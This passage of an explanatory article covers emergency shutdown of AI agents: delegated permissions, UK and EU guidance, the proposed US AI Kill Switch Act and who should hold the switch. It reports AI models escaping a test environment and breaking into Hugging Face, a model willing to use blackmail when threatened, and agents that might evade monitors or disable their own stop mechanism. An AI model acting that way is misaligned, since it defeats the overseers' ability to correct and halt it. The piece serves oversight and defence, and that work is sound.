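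Delegation complicates this approach. Wu finds no consistent rule for how much authority a sub-agent should inherit from the agent that assigns its task. The safest default is to give the sub-agent only the permissions it needs for its part of the task, and to end those permissions when the main agent's end. Revoking the main agent's access would then stop both agents.

### Official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August 2026 that covers stopping AI agents. According to Gulf News, it advises that an emergency control may have to do more than stop an agent's own processes. It may also have to restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the computers running its model. The guidance also recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require, using several layers of protection, and watching for attempts to gain wider access.

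Disconnecting an agent from its model stops it from planning further steps, even if its program is still running on several machines. However, scripts it has already written and changes it has already scheduled run without the model, so staff must find and stop those separately. The agent's program may also switch automatically to another company's model when the first is unavailable, so staff need to block that too.

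Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to halt it in a safe state using a stop button or similar procedure. The article covers an AI agent only if its use counts as high-risk, which can include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

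The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, also prioritizes a safe state. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and other countries published joint principles for using AI in these systems. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. Cutting an agent's network access could be harmful if a pump depends on the agent's commands, so a conventional controller has to be ready to take over.

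Gulf News reports that, after one of OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause if nobody can reach a conclusion, much as Fairhurst's network breakers trip when in-band reports keep going missing. Thirty minutes may still be too long for some agents, since one that acts every two seconds could take 900 actions in that time.

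### What the US bills would do

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

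The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and the company and its affiliates together earn at least $500 million a year from it. The department would have to review these definitions every year. Without updates, falling computing prices could move a system below the threshold even though it was no less capable.

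Each company would need to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off particular users, end all access and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup system.

The department could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be any of the following:

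- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last category is broad. It includes an AI system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. A coding agent that deletes a hospital's test database against instructions might qualify. The required response would have to be proportionate, so the department could not justify a complete shutdown just by showing that an incident met the definition.

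The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, happened during an evaluation, so the bill might not have covered it. That could depend on whether a model that has escaped its test environment still counts as being tested, which the bill does not specify.

Timing is another weakness. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, whereas Ash's disable condition acts in half a minute. The department could hear of an incident sooner from other sources, but it could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The law would be more useful for keeping a dangerous model switched off than for preventing the first harm.

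The follow-up rules are stronger. A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its telemetry, tell affected users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through audits, telemetry, inspections or other forensic work, which guards against false confirmation, a risk with any disable command.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A shutdown the company opposed could therefore last a week before the department's deadline. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

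Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A model earning $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be far more than the company would make by leaving the model on. But a model earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine. For companies that large, the government might have to rely on its power under the bill to seek a court order.

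The other two federal proposals are narrower or less direct. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service.

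The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for organizations that have agents on their networks. The standards would cover finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). For other organizations, the standards would be guidance. Of the three proposals, this one would do most to help an operator use its own switch, because an operator has to know an agent is there before disabling it.

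None of these bills had become law by early October. The Indian Express (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act as stalled in September, and Stanciuc (2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no movement on AI legislation. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In an executive order on 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider emergency shutoffs for advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order does not itself require companies to install shutoffs. About two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required them.

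### Who should hold the switch

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that a developer should not discover during an emergency that it cannot stop its own model. A statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says no law guarantees this ability today. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* also welcomes the government's power to act when a deployed system poses serious risks. Competition gives companies a reason to keep a profitable model running, which is a case for letting someone else order a halt.

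Critics reply that AI is too widespread for one switch to stop. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find every copy first. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. A command from the developer will not reach that copy unless its operator cooperates.

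This argument is decisive against a universal switch, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not create one. It would apply to models that large companies offer through hosted services. Each request to these models passes through computers that the company operates or rents, so the company can refuse it. The law might not cover a capable model if its developer published the weights and earned too little from hosting it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, who recommends that organizations control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

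Critics also warn that a central shutdown would disable many working services. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could fail if a model suddenly became unavailable. Companies temporarily lost access to new Anthropic models in June 2026 because of US export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

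The cost rule used for Ash also shows when a central shutdown makes sense. Suppose 10,000 companies depend on a model and each loses $5,000 for every hour without it. Stopping the model for four hours costs them $200 million in total, while one company that stops only its own agent for four hours loses $20,000. If the suspected fault would cause $1 million of damage at that company and none elsewhere, a local stop is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds about 2%, and a central stop is worthwhile only when it exceeds about 99.5%.

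If the same fault could cause $1 million of damage at every company, the possible harm rises to $10 billion and the threshold for a central stop falls to about 2% as well. A central switch is therefore most useful when the fault is in the model itself, or when many operators cannot act in time. For a fault at one customer, the developer can suspend that customer's access and leave the rest running.

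The third dispute is over who should have the authority to stop an agent. IT Brew asks whether, when an agent is part of a company's software, the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that under the House bill, the Trump administration would decide when to order a shutdown. The bill names the official who decides and the court that can review the decision, but its broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario gives that official considerable discretion.

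| | Developer-held switch | Government-ordered switch | Operator-local switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company that runs the model | A public official, whose order the company carries out | The organization using the agent |
| Copies it can stop | Those the developer hosts | Those hosted by companies the law covers | Agents on the operator's own systems |
| Services at risk | All that depend on the model, or selected customers | The same, depending on the order | The operator's own and those that rely on them |
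| Source of authority | Control of the service and contracts with customers | Legislation | Control of its own systems |
| Main weakness | The developer may hesitate or not see local harm | The order may come late or be too broad | The operator may lack the evidence or skill to act |

All three switches can also be attacked. The Indian Express warns that attackers could take over a kill switch. This would be worst with a central switch, because a single false command could disable thousands of services. An agent might also try to disable the switch. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models was willing to use blackmail and deception when its continued operation was threatened. An agent should therefore have no permission to change its own credentials, its monitor or the system that can stop it.

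Some experts have suggested building the switch into the chips that run AI models, according to The Indian Express. That could reach copies outside the developer's control, but redesigning chips could take years and would not affect those already in use. It would also require deciding who may send the command and how a chip could verify it.

An operator can prepare for a central shutdown before these disputes are settled. Barlet and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model, plan a fallback for the important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. A second model is a good fallback during a provider outage, but if the agent itself is misbehaving, switching models could let it continue. Staff should therefore disable automatic model switching when they stop an agent, and have a person or a simple fixed procedure take over its essential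 work.
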